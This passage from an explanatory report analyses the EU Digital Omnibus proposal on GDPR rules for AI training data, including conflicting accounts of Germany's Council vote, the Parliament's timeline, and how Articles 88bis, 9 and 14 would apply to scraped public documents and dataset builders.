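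noyb and Rudl give conflicting accounts of Germany's position. noyb says that the Council approved the AI clause with German support, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Cornelißen also gives those three countries, but cites the website that published Rudl's article, so his account is not independent confirmation.

Both accounts could be partly right, because the governments voted on a whole package. In September noyb had published a German paper and called it a proposal for "massive liberalization" of the rules for AI companies. Rudl reports that Germany's objections included the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Germany probably favoured looser rules for AI but voted against the package for other reasons. If so, noyb's statement is misleading about the vote, but not about Germany's view on AI training.

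The Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees share responsibility for the proposal. MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) that their joint draft report in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for data subjects' rights. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October the political camps were still far from agreement, as Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Rudl expects the Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027, so the final text will come later.

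### The claim's steps under the proposed law

If the Council's version became law unchanged and a company crawled the five sample documents to train a model, all five would still contain personal data when the crawler copied them. Publication still would not count as permission. The company could cite Article 88bis for its interest in developing AI, but unless noyb's reading prevailed, it would still have to show that it needed the residents' home addresses from the council minutes and that its interest outweighed the residents'.

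If the company had used suitable filters, the new exception might cover the blogger's illness, or what a forum member wrote about someone else's depression. It would not cover the man's conviction in the news report, because it applies to Article 9 and the Commission did not propose a similar exception for convictions under Article 10. The company would still need an EU or national law that authorised it to use the report.

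The amendment would also keep a duty to inform people when public data about them is used. The Commission proposed to relax the duty to inform in Article 13 but not the one in Article 14, which applies to scraped text, and Article 88c would require "enhanced transparency". Responsibility would not shift to the original publisher either, because the new duties to filter, remove and protect data would fall on the controller that develops the AI.

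The AI clause would not cover some dataset builders. Şilcenco and colleagues could probably use it because they collected their shop reviews for work with language models, but a linguist who compiles a dialect corpus for other linguists to read could not. The linguist might benefit more from another part of the Commission's proposal, which defines scientific research broadly enough to include work that also serves a commercial interest. The EDPB and the EDPS support a common definition, while EDRi fears that companies would use this one to present ordinary product development as research.

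Even if noyb is right about the AI clause, the training would be lawful because of the purpose of the processing, not because the data was public. noyb itself objects that the clause would cover any personal data an AI company can obtain, including private chats. A builder who wrote that a dataset complies "since only publicly available information was collected" would still be giving the wrong reason.
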